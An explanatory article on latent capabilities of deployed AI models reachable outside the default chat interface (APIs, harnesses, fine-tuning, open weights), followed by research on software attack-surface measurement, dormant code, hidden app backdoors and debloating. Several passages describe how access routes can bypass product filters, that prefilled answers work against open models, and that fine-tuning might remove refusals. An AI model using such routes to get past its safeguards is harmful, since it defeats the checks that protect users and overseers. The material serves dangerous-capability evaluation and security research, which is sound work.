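# Latent capabilities reachable outside the default interface of deployed AI systems

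## What the default interface shows and what it leaves out

A latent capability is something an AI model can do but does not show under given conditions. Most people use a model through its default interface, which is usually a chat website or phone app with its standard settings. Companies build these products around large language models, which are networks trained on text, and a product exposes only part of what its model can do. Programmers, researchers and attackers reach the same models by other routes and sometimes get quite different behaviour. Anyone who tests an AI system for dangerous abilities therefore has to ask which routes the test covered.

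In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's ChatGPT gave some subscribers newer models outside the chat window than inside it. The app had a Chat tab for conversation, a Work tab for an agent that carries out longer jobs, and a separate Codex entry for programming. OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Four days later, Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reported that Plus subscribers could use Astra in Work and Codex, while the top model in their chat window was still the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 22, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Work and Codex, and its *ChatGPT release notes* described them as "separate from the models available in Chat". The next day, TechRadar's headline *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat* slightly overstated the restriction. Customers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans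 could pick Astra in Chat, where OpenAI labelled it GPT-6 Pro and limited it to 50 messages a week on the cheapest Pro plan. Developers could also send requests to Astra from their own software, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced that month. GPT-6 Sol reached Chat for paying users on October 7. In November, OpenAI again put a model, GPT-6.2, into Work and Codex while "regular Chat keeps its existing model choices", according to its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

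The tabs differed in more than the choice of model. The programmer Willison (2026) compared them in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* at the end of August, before GPT-6 came out. Work could run code with internet access, drive a full Chrome browser, keep files between sessions, start sub-agents (further model sessions that take on parts of a job) and run prompts on a schedule. Chat could also run code, but a proxy blocked its outside connections. Willison had seen Chat install software packages in January, but found in August that this no longer seemed to work, and wished for a better changelog. Someone who asked in Chat that month whether ChatGPT could download a program and run it against a live website would have concluded that it could not, although it could in Work.

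### From the user's message to the answer

That wrong conclusion comes from using one name for both the model and the system. The model is the trained network. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In use, the network takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The system is the model plus everything the provider has put around it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting "credit assignment problem", in which an outsider who sees only a product's answers cannot reliably attribute them to the language model inside. One of the paper's examples is a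 model with a calculator attached, which does better at arithmetic than the model alone.

Providers do not publish the whole path a user's question takes through a chat product, and the order of the steps may vary, but the main ones are roughly as follows.

The system has to choose a model, and in ChatGPT the choice depends on the user's plan, the thinking level they have picked and how much they have already asked that week. With GPT-6 selected, Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, and Astra answers at the level named Pro. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is automatically moved to GPT-5.6. Until September 14, ChatGPT could also automatically switch Plus and Pro subscribers from Instant to a reasoning model. OpenAI then ended this switching for those plans, except for safety purposes (some systems send risky requests to a weaker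 model), but *ChatGPT Business models and limits* still described automatic reasoning behind the Instant label for business customers. In October OpenAI told Plus and Pro users that writing "think harder" in a message would not change the thinking level. OpenAI's documentation is sometimes unclear about which model is answering. Its release notes for October 7 list GPT-6 Luna for free users, while its help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

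Next, the system assembles the text that the model will receive. It puts a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user usually cannot see, before the user's question. It may also add notes from earlier conversations and the user's saved preferences. Michaelov and colleagues write that the overwhelming majority of chat products use a hidden and undocumented system prompt, and that Anthropic's Claude is one of the few for which the provider publishes any part of it. Models react strongly to small changes in wording, so text that the user never sees can change the answer considerably. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what its *Model Release Notes* list as a "Personality System Prompt Update", a title that suggests the network itself did not change.

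Then come the settings for generating text. The network gives each candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software usually turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is a number called the temperature. Take two tokens whose scores differ by 2. At *T* = 1 the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as likely as the other, and at *T* = 0.5 about 55 times. By lowering the temperature a provider makes the model's less likely continuations rarer still without touching the network. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, have a further setting for how much of that work they do. OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10, 2026, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and by mistake it also shortened the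 Extended setting, which it restored on February 4. For three and a half weeks, people who had chosen Extended thinking got less of it than before, from the same model under the same name.

While working on an answer, the model may call tools such as web search, a code environment or the user's connected apps. The product's designers decide which tools exist and who can turn them off. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to chat products and to the matching models outside those products. They could disable the tools in ChatGPT and Claude but not web search in Gemini, Google's chatbot, so they asked it in the prompt not to search.

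Safeguards act at several points. OpenAI describes those of GPT-5.6 as protections trained into the model together with real-time checks and monitoring. Refusal training changes the network itself, so its effects remain wherever the network is used, including outside the default interface. A filter that scans the user's message or the model's draft is a separate program, which a provider can attach to one product and leave off another. Finally, the product formats the answer, adds citations and, in most commercial systems, replaces the model's reasoning with a summary.

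An outsider can keep some of these steps constant. Wang and colleagues used one subscription tier per provider, turned off memory and opened a new chat for every question, but they could not confirm that the product and its counterpart outside the default interface ran the same version of the model.

### The access surfaces

An access surface is a way of reaching a model. The chat interface lets users control their messages and any settings the product displays. Four other surfaces are relevant below.

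An application programming interface (API) lets software send requests to a model directly. The developer writes the system prompt, supplies the tools, sets the temperature where the provider permits it, and picks the model by name, often in a dated version such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. The available models also differ from those in the product. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Terra through its API but does not let users select it in ordinary Chat. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged.

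Even an API withholds some controls that could help people find a model's latent capabilities. An article published by the technology publisher O'Reilly describes what the big providers restrict. Developers usually cannot prefill an answer, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. Anthropic allowed this until its Claude 4.6 models. Developers also mostly cannot see the probabilities behind each token. Google returns them for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. The article describes these restrictions as policy choices but acknowledges reasons for them, since attackers have used prefilled answers effectively against open models and rivals can use token probabilities to copy a model.

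A harness is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and a working loop. ChatGPT Work is in effect a harness that OpenAI runs. A developer with an API key can build another one, with features that OpenAI never offered. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the harness can significantly affect performance even when the underlying model stays the same.

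With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and hosts the result. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators use fine-tuning because it helps bring out harmful latent behaviour and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. But fine-tuning also changes the network, which makes it harder to tell whether the model already had a behaviour that appears afterwards or has just learned it.

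Users have the most control when they download a model's weights, the numbers that training has set inside the network. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight if its developer provides all the weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to compute the model's whole probability distribution for any input. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides what system, if any, to put around it. The provider's hidden prompt and filters are gone, and the provider can't update the downloaded copy. Refusals learned in training remain unless the user trains them out.

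Professional evaluators can sometimes negotiate for access that no ordinary customer gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access and includes in it training data, logs and "helpful-only" models, which are versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. But Charnock and colleagues report that many evaluators can only send queries and read outputs, and that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

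### Why a behaviour may not appear

Suppose a user pastes a program into a chat product and asks it to find the security flaws, but gets a page of general advice on safe coding. There are at least four possible explanations.

1. The product does not offer the capability. The user had reached a limit and a smaller model answered, or the job requires running the program and the product has no way to run it.
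2. A safeguard suppresses it. The model could name the flaw, but its training or a line in the system prompt steers it towards generalities.
3. Nobody has found the input that triggers it. The same model names the flaw when someone asks about one function at a time, or puts a worked example ahead of the question.
4. The model lacks it. No wording or setting will get the flaw out of this network.

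The user sees the same page of advice in every case. An outright refusal would only partly narrow the possible explanations, because a model can refuse a task it could not have done anyway. The explanations can also overlap. Notebookcheck connected the staged release of Astra both to scarce computing capacity and to OpenAI's rating of the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, so a model's absence from a menu may be both a product decision and a safeguard.

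To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator has to change one part of the system and observe the result, which the default interface prevents. Moving to another surface tests whether the product was the obstacle. To test for safeguards, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators query a helpful-only model, switch off the filters, or read the system prompt to see whether it forbids the answer. The model's unedited reasoning can also help, since it may show that an apparently weak performance was a refusal. It is harder to test whether an undiscovered input would bring out the capability, because evaluators can only keep trying more inputs. Sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator used.

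Researchers can therefore infer that a capability is truly absent only by ruling out other explanations, and that inference is only as good as the search behind it. Success is much easier to interpret. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed product as sufficient for an existence proof, because if the chat product identifies a real flaw, and not by a lucky guess, then the system can find flaws of that kind. This leaves open how much of the success is due to the network itself.

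The phrase "under given conditions" in the definition of latent capability means that a capability is latent relative to a surface. In August 2026, for example, driving a web browser was latent in Chat but visible in Work. It is harder to decide how broad the conditions can be before the term becomes meaningless. A network can learn a great many new things with enough further training, so if the conditions included unlimited training, nearly everything would be latent in nearly every model. Elicitation, the usual term for bringing out a hidden capability, covers only what the model can already do. Under-elicitation means failing to bring out all of what it can already do.

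### Capability and tendency

What a model can do is different from its propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. This is a difference in how often the model suggested help, and it would be odd to infer from it that the model was unable to do so through the API.

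One way to distinguish capability from tendency is by how often a behaviour occurs under each combination of prompt, settings and tools. Capability concerns the highest rate anyone can reach by choosing the combination, while tendency concerns the average rate across the combinations people actually use. The default interface is therefore a sensible place to measure tendency for that product's users, but a poor place to look for capability.

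Even a tendency is easy to miss if it is weak. If a behaviour appears in one answer in a thousand, a tester who collects 100 independent answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90). ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day, according to figures cited by Wang and colleagues, so at that rate they would encounter the behaviour more than a million times daily.

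## Attack-surface measurement: counting the ways into a system

The access surfaces of an AI model differ in what they let a user do and in how hard they are to reach. Security researchers have tried to measure the same two properties of ordinary software since the early 2000s. In their terms, a system's attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can send data into it or get data out. One reason to measure it is that a count of known bugs is a poor guide to security. Howard, Pincus and Wing point out in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* that such a count misses undiscovered bugs and treats all bugs alike, even though some are much easier to exploit than others.

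### Howard's count for Windows

Michael Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, published an informal measure of Windows' attack surface in February 2003. He reviewed past attacks on Windows, listed 17 features that attackers tended to use, and weighted each one. Pincus and Wing later added three more, for the scripts and add-ons that Internet Explorer and Outlook Express would run.

An open socket, where a program listens for network connections, has a weight of 1.0. A named pipe is a similar connection, but outsiders generally cannot reach it over the internet, so its weight is 0.8. A background service has a weight of 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's powers, for a total of 2.1 if both apply. The sum of the weights across the whole machine is its Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

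Howard and colleagues calculated a quotient of 598.3 for Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed. Following Microsoft's security checklist, which meant disabling services, deleting unnecessary accounts and tightening permissions, lowered it to 395.4. The checklist lowered the quotient less on Windows 2000, from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines set up according to the checklist escaped the Code Red worm. Windows 2000 normally came with the web server switched on. Many people affected by the Code Red or Nimda worms, including one of the paper's authors, had no idea they were running a web server.

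Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total, which adds together sockets, user accounts and file permissions. Two machines can have the same score and be open to quite different attacks. A low score may also reflect only default settings, in which case the owner can turn on features one by one until the system is as exposed as any other. Howard and colleagues would still call such a system safer in a global sense if nearly all its users, say 95%, left the settings alone. They also advise against comparing Windows with Linux, because the lists of features and the threats would differ.

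### Entry points, channels and stored data

Howard's list depended on expert knowledge of Windows. *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) reports that his method was hard to replicate. When Manadhata and Wing tried something similar on Linux, they identified 14 classes of feature but had no basis for weighting them, so they used unweighted counts.

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, replaced the list of features with a general definition. They observed that many attackers send data into a system or receive data from it, so the parts of the system that matter are the ones that data passes through on its way in or out.

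The first component, *M*, is the set of entry points and exit points. An entry point is a function (the paper's term is "method") that receives data from outside, and an exit point is one that sends data out. A function that receives outside data indirectly also counts. If one function in a web server takes a user's login details and passes them to another that checks them, both are entry points. The second component, *C*, is the set of channels, such as sockets, through which an outsider connects to the system. The third, *I*, is the set of untrusted data items, which are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that the program and an outsider share. An attacker can, for example, write something to a file that the program reads later. The attack surface is the triple ⟨*M*, *C*, *I*⟩.

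Counting the members of each set would treat them all as equally useful to an attacker. The paper therefore gives each resource *r* a ratio:

*der*(*r*) = damage potential of *r* / effort needed to use *r*.

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do to the system by using the resource. For a function it depends on the privilege with which the function runs, because an attacker who takes over the function acquires that privilege. For a channel it depends on the protocol, and for a data item on its type. Effort has a narrow meaning here, namely the work of getting the access rights that the resource requires. The measurement is then three sums:

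⟨ Σ<sub>*m*∈*M*</sub> *der*(*m*), Σ<sub>*c*∈*C*</sub> *der*(*c*), Σ<sub>*i*∈*I*</sub> *der*(*i*) ⟩.

Whoever does the measuring has to choose the numbers. For the mail servers below, Manadhata and colleagues gave 5 to functions that run as root (the Unix account with full privileges) and 3 to functions that run as an ordinary logged-in user. For effort, they gave 1 to functions that anyone can call without logging in and 3 to functions that require a login. A root function open to everybody contributes 5/1 = 5, while an ordinary user's function that requires a login contributes 3/3 = 1.

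### Two mail servers and two file servers

Manadhata and colleagues applied the method to two IMAP servers, which let people read mail stored on a central machine, and two FTP daemons, which transfer files. To find entry and exit points, they searched the source code for functions that call standard C input and output routines. They marked where each program changes its privilege or checks a login, and worked out which functions run before and after those points. To find channels and files, they ran each program's default installation and watched what it opened.

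| Server | Functions | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier (mail) | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus (mail) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
| ProFTPD (files) | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD (files) | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Courier's channel score comes from two network channels open to anyone, at 1/1 each, and one local socket that requires a login on the machine, at 1/4. Cyrus has one more network channel, through which users edit their mail filters. Courier's data score of 72.13 comes from 74 items that only root can access, at 1/5 each, 13 that need an ordinary login, at 1/3 each, and 53 that are open to everyone, at 1/1 each. The last group makes up almost three quarters of the data score.

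The paper gives Courier's function score as 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3 = 522.00, but those terms add up to 473.67. It gives ProFTPD's as 312.99, but the printed counts give 322.00. Neither correction changes which server of a pair scores higher.

Neither mail server is better on all three sums, so Manadhata and colleagues leave it to the administrator to decide which sum matters most. An administrator worried about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine would choose Cyrus, and one worried about open channels would choose Courier.

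They also tested how much the results depend on the chosen numbers by varying the gap between successive levels of privilege or access from 1 to 20. Courier had a higher function score than Cyrus for almost all the gaps, because it has many more entry and exit points. The ranking of the two file servers depended on the gaps. With a gap of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1672.1. The paper recommends a medium gap between privilege levels, although the values it used for its own results (3, 4 and 5) are only 1 apart. So when two programs have about the same number of functions, their ranking can depend on how much worse the evaluator considers losing a root account than a lesser one.

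### Evidence for the measure, and its limits

Manadhata and colleagues checked their assumptions in two ways. One was an email survey of twenty experienced Linux administrators. Nineteen agreed that the measure should include functions, nineteen agreed on channels, and seventeen on data. Fourteen agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource, and four disagreed. Only nine thought that a channel's protocol indicates the damage an attacker can do through it, and some of the others argued that the damage depends on the function that processes the incoming data.

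The other check used 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between January 2004 and February 2006. Many covered several flaws, or rated a flaw differently for different versions of Windows, which gave 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a function that an attacker would use, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Microsoft's severity ratings rose with the privilege of the function and fell with the access rights an attacker needed, as the ratio predicts. But Microsoft bases those ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are nearly the same as damage and effort. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about where real attacks happen, and the paper leaves comparing its scores with real attacks to future work.

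The history of the Sasser worm is a better argument for reducing the attack surface, though the paper offers it only as an anecdote. Sasser exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version.

The published scores are also too low. Manadhata and colleagues call them "under-approximations" because they found no tool that could trace data from function to function. They identified only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none in the file servers. Watching a program run can also miss a channel that it opens only in unusual circumstances. The catalogue of things to count was also far from complete. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli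 (2021) reviewed 1,444 vulnerability reports and weakness descriptions and found 254 attack-surface components that were new to the literature. On average, earlier work had covered 6.7% of the source-code components they identified.

A program's attack surface indicates how easily attackers could reach whatever flaws exist and how much damage they could do. It doesn't measure code quality, so a program may have a large surface and few flaws, or the reverse. Manadhata and colleagues prove in their formal model that if system A's attack surface contains all of system B's and something more, then, all else being equal, A is open to every potential attack on B and at least one other.

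Changes that shrink an attack surface often affect security in other ways, so a smaller surface is not necessarily safer. Engineers can shrink a surface by closing channels, restricting accounts or removing unused code, but also by uninstalling security software, an example Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) give in *A Survey on Security Metrics*. They took the point from *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, in which Nayak, Marino and colleagues note that building security mechanisms into an operating system may enlarge its attack surface while making it more secure.

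### The exercised attack surface

Nayak and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the surface attackers actually use. In 2014 they proposed counting the distinct vulnerabilities that attackers try to exploit on one computer in one month. For a computer *h* with product *p* installed during month *m*, the exercised attack surface is

*EAS*(*h*, *p*, *m*) = | { *v* ∈ *V*<sub>*p*</sub> : at least one attack on *h* in month *m* uses *v* } |,

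where *V*<sub>*p*</sub> is the set of the product's vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited anywhere. Adding this up over the installed products gives the figure for the whole computer. As Dumitraș (2014), in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*, explains, it varies from month to month with the attackers' choice of targets, even if the computer stays the same.

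The data came from Symantec's security software, which sent nearly 300 million reports from 6.3 million computers over four years. Nayak and colleagues studied Windows, Internet Explorer, Microsoft Office and Adobe Reader, and counted an attack only if the computer had the vulnerable product installed. Attackers had exploited about 15% of the known vulnerabilities in these products, and no more than 35% in any single version. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not reliably indicate how much attackers used them. Versions of Internet Explorer had about as many exploited vulnerabilities as versions of Reader, or more, but Reader's exercised surface was roughly ten times as large until Reader 10. It then fell by three orders of magnitude, probably because Adobe had begun running Reader in a sandbox, which limits what malicious code can do to the rest of the computer.

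Attacks were also concentrated on a single vulnerability. For the ten most attacked Windows vulnerabilities, the paper lists how many attacks used each one and whether users could have switched off the vulnerable component. The vulnerability that the Conficker worm exploited drew 17.9 million attacks, against 56,000 for the next on the list, and users could not switch off its component. They could have switched off the components for six of the other nine, but this would have stopped less than 1% of the attacks on the ten. If Conficker's vulnerability is excluded, those six account for 67% of the remaining attacks.

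Nayak and colleagues list ways their sample may be skewed. Symantec could detect only exploits it knew about, and people who install security software may be more careful than others. The reports also record attempts that the software blocked, so they don't show which attempts would have succeeded.

The main objection to the idea itself, raised by Pendleton and colleagues, is that attackers may in future use a part of the surface they have never used. They consider the exercised surface useful for analysing past incidents but possibly unsuitable for measuring future security. Attackers do look for new routes when the old ones stop working. Dumitraș mentions that in 2013 the author of Blackhole, a package of ready-made attacks, advertised a budget of $100,000 for exploits of vulnerabilities not yet publicly known.

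For an AI product, the nearest equivalent of Symantec's reports would be the provider's logs of the prompts and tools people have used. The same objection applies, because the logs can't show a capability that nobody has yet elicited.

### An invented example for an AI model

Suppose a company offers the same model through a chat website, an API that lets developers connect it to tools, and a fine-tuning service. An evaluator scores each access surface the way Manadhata and colleagues scored the functions of a mail server. The numbers are invented.

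| Access surface | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Tool-calling API | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning service | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

Chat gets the lowest effort score because anyone can open the website, while the other two require a developer account. If the evaluator tests the model only through chat, the test covers 1/4.5, or about 22%, of the measured surface. (A full measurement would have three sums, and the untrusted data items would include the model's saved notes on its users and any shared files that it reads.)

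The 22% and the remaining 78% are shares of a total that leaves out probability, so they don't measure how much of the risk the test has dealt with or the chance of harm from the rest. In ordinary risk analysis, the risk from a set of events is Σ *p*(*e*) · *C*(*e*), the sum of each event's probability times its consequences. Manadhata and colleagues use the ratio of damage to effort as the consequence. The probability would be the chance that a given function has an exploitable flaw, but this is hard to estimate, so they cautiously set it to 1 for every resource.

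Suppose the chance that someone can get seriously harmful help from the model is 1% through chat, 10% through the API and 50% through fine-tuning. The products are 0.01, 0.15 and 1.00, so chat accounts for less than 1% of the risk. If we swap the chances for chat and fine-tuning, chat accounts for about 75% of the risk. Chat's share of the attack surface is 22% in both cases.

The percentage also depends on how the evaluator divides up the ways into the system. If the company split its API into two services with the same model and tools, the total would rise to 6 and chat's share would fall to 17%, although no customer could do anything new.

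Other difficulties arise because a model differs from a mail server, and the most serious one concerns damage potential. The designers of Unix decided what a root account can do, so an administrator knows before measuring anything what an attacker could do with one. But nobody knows in advance what a customer can get a model to do with tools or after fine-tuning. Evaluators run tests to find out, and the 3 and the 4 in the table are guesses at the answer.

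The measure of effort also fits AI systems badly. Manadhata and colleagues count only the work of obtaining access rights, which for most AI services means opening an account and paying. The later work of finding the right prompt, building a harness or collecting training examples is usually harder. An evaluator could add that work to the denominator, but it varies greatly with the user's skill, and Manadhata and colleagues deliberately make no assumptions about the attacker's abilities.

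Even the 22% is only partly covered, because a chat window accepts any text. The programmers of a mail server, by contrast, can list the commands it accepts. On the other hand, all three surfaces lead to the same network, and a simple sum does not account for this overlap. If the model explains in chat how to exploit a piece of software, the evaluator has learned something about the API without testing it.

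A count of entry points also leaves out the effect of combining them. A customer might fine-tune the model and then connect it to tools, which could be worse than doing either alone. Howard's measure had a related weakness because it gave a socket the same weight whether the service behind it ran as an administrator or as an ordinary user.

Manadhata and colleagues intend their scores only for comparing similar systems. For example, a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores higher than a system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999, but the first is intuitively safer. They do not expect such extremes among similar programs. However, the access surfaces of an AI model are not much alike, and a fine-tuning service that let customers remove the model's refusals might be like the entry point with a ratio of 999.

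The theorem about larger surfaces transfers more easily, because it needs no weights. If a company adds a fine-tuning service to a product that already has chat and an API, and changes nothing else, people can still do everything they could do with the model before, as well as some new things. Howard and colleagues' advice to compare systems one class of feature at a time, instead of relying on the total, also transfers. An evaluator who followed it would report that the test covered chat but not the API or fine-tuning, instead of reporting the 22%.

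## Dormant code: what unused functions do to security

Programs usually ship with a lot of dormant code, which their users never run in normal operation. Three of the web applications discussed below include packages by outside developers, and at least 84% of the code in those packages did not run during long automated tests. Dormant code can still matter for security, because attackers do not limit themselves to normal operation and a later change can bring the code into use.

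How much unused code affects security depends on why it does not run. Dead code cannot run. The Unix command rm deletes files, and one of its options prints a message for each one. If a developer removes only that option, the lines that print the messages remain, but the condition for running them can never be true. Disabled code runs once someone changes a setting. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, comes with file uploads switched off, although the upload code is on the server. Unreached code is not blocked by any setting, but nothing calls it yet. A library, which is a collection of functions that many programs share, may contain a function that no program on a given computer uses.

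Dead code can't run unless someone edits the program, but an unreached library function can start running as soon as the user installs another program that calls it. Turning a feature off in the settings doesn't always keep attackers from using its code either. *Less is More* (Amin Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019) mentions an attack on a plugin for the blogging software WordPress that worked even when the plugin was disabled, because its code was still on the server.

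### Chains with a missing link

*Sleeping Giants* (Kreyssig, Houy et al., 2025) measures how close the unreached code in Java libraries is to being dangerous. Java programs can turn an object into a stream of bytes and later rebuild it. The rebuilding is called deserialization, and it can set off calls to other functions. If a program rebuilds objects from bytes an attacker supplied, the attacker can choose objects whose calls lead, one after another, to something harmful, such as running a command. Security researchers call this sequence a gadget chain, and every function in it is legitimate code from the program or its libraries. In a dormant chain, a link is missing, so the attacker cannot reach the harmful function.

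One dormant chain is in spring-beans, part of the Spring framework. It ends in a function that can run other functions by name, but rebuilding an object does not lead to the start of the chain. Any other library in the same application could add the missing call, and the maintainers of spring-beans would not see it in their own updates. Chains often cross libraries, as they do in 15 of the 34 attacks of this kind in a standard collection.

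Kreyssig and colleagues started with 1,100 widely used libraries and kept the 533 in which at least one class (a template for objects) allowed this kind of rebuilding. Their software made up to three kinds of small changes to each library, imitating what a careless developer or a malicious contributor might do. They then ran three detection tools on the original and changed versions. In 139 of the 533 libraries (26.08%), the tools reported chains in the changed version that they had not reported in the original.

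Detection tools of this sort raise many false alarms, so three of the researchers checked the reports by hand. They set aside chains with less serious endings, which left 1,990 chains in 126 libraries, and stopped checking a library once they found a real chain. They confirmed dormant chains in 53 libraries, about 10% of the 533. In 26 of those 53, a single kind of change was enough to complete the chain.

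The experiment altered far more than a small edit would, so the 26.08% is not the chance that a small edit opens a chain, although one may be enough to complete a single chain. In the 208 libraries that received all three kinds of change, two of the kinds altered an average of 234 and 415 classes per library. The 53 may be too low, because the researchers tested each library alone and so left out chains that cross libraries.

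The tools also disagreed widely. With all applicable changes made, one tool reported new chains in 101 libraries and another in only 8. The second tool follows a chain for at most five functions, so it would have missed 31 of the 53 confirmed chains, which were longer.

However, much dormant code poses no present danger. For a thesis, Durmaz (2024) built a tool that checks whether applications call vulnerable functions in shared libraries. He ran it on the main software repository of Ubuntu 20.04, a version of Linux. Of the vulnerabilities he could match by function name, about 52% were in dormant library code, and only about 14% of the packages that depend on libraries were affected. Durmaz points out that news of a vulnerability in a shared library can prompt hasty patching, which may cause worse problems than the vulnerability, so it is useful to know which applications call the vulnerable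 function.

Durmaz's 52% is based on the calls that applications made at one point in time, while Kreyssig and colleagues examined how small a change would make dormant code exploitable. A vulnerability in dormant code may be harmless for years and become exploitable when an application adds one call.

### Secret inputs in ordinary apps

Someone has to change the code before the unused functions in the Java libraries can be triggered, but some mobile apps contain hidden functions that anyone can trigger by typing the right text into an ordinary input box. Zhao, Zuo and colleagues searched 150,000 Android apps for such functions (*Automatic Uncovering of Hidden Behaviors From Input Validation in Mobile Apps*, 2020).

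Their tool, InputScope, analyses an app's code without running it. It traces the text a user types to the places where the app compares it with another value, then works out what that value is. If the value is a fixed string in the app's code and the screen does not mention it, it may be a secret. InputScope guesses the string's purpose from the pattern of comparisons. A string that the app accepts in place of the user's own password is probably a master password. Several strings that each trigger a different action are probably secret commands. Strings that all lead to the same result are probably a blacklist of forbidden words.

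InputScope flagged 12,706 apps for what the paper calls backdoor secrets, including 501 with master passwords and 6,013 with secret commands. It also flagged 4,028 apps with blacklists. Many of the secret commands were for debugging, and the developers had left them in the released apps. One app with more than 10 million installations lets owners lock a lost phone remotely, but a master password bypasses the lock on the owner's private apps. A diary app opens when given a master password, even though it displays "wrong password".

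Zhao and colleagues checked 70 popular apps by hand and found eight false positives and one misclassification, which gives the paper's accuracy figure of 87.14%. All eight false positives were among the 50 apps that InputScope had flagged for backdoors, an error rate of 16%. At that rate, the 12,706 apps flagged for backdoors would fall to about 10,700. This correction is rough because the hand check covered only apps from the two app stores and no preinstalled ones. InputScope flagged apps preinstalled on Samsung phones more than twice as often as apps from Google Play (15.96% against 6.86%). It also misses some secrets, for example when an app fetches the string from a server.

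These functions don't fit well into any of the three categories above. Users can reach them through the default interface, and they stay dormant only because few people know what to type. A tester who tried a few hundred wrong passwords on the diary app would probably have concluded that only its owner could open it. Zhao and colleagues found the password because they could inspect the code.

### Taking the unused code out

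Debloating removes code or features that a program's users do not need. It is one way to shrink the program's attack surface and reduce any risk from dormant code.

Amin Azad and colleagues tested removing unused code from four PHP web applications: MediaWiki, WordPress, the database manager phpMyAdmin, and the online shop platform Magento. To find out what each application needed, they recorded which code ran on the server while scripts followed 46 online tutorials, a program clicked and typed at random for 12 hours under each type of user account, and a crawler and a vulnerability scanner explored the pages. They then deleted the code that had not run. Deleting only whole files removed an average of 33.1% of the code, and deleting unused functions as well removed 46.8%.

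They had also located 69 known vulnerabilities in the source code, mostly the severest ones reported since 2013, and counted how many disappeared.

| Application | Vulnerabilities located | Gone after deleting unused files | Gone after deleting unused functions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |

Removing the unused functions eliminated 27 of the 69 vulnerabilities, or 39%. Several of those eliminated from phpMyAdmin were in rarely used features, such as importing ZIP files or searching and replacing text by pattern. The remaining vulnerabilities tended to be in code that everybody uses. One was a flaw in how phpMyAdmin encrypts cookies, which every page has to check. In WordPress, 18 of the 20 vulnerabilities remained because most were in its core, which handles tasks like logins and comments.

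Amin Azad and colleagues also ran eight working exploits against the applications, and four of them failed after debloating. All these results depend on the usage that was recorded. A site whose visitors need ZIP imports would have to keep the code that handles them, including its vulnerability.

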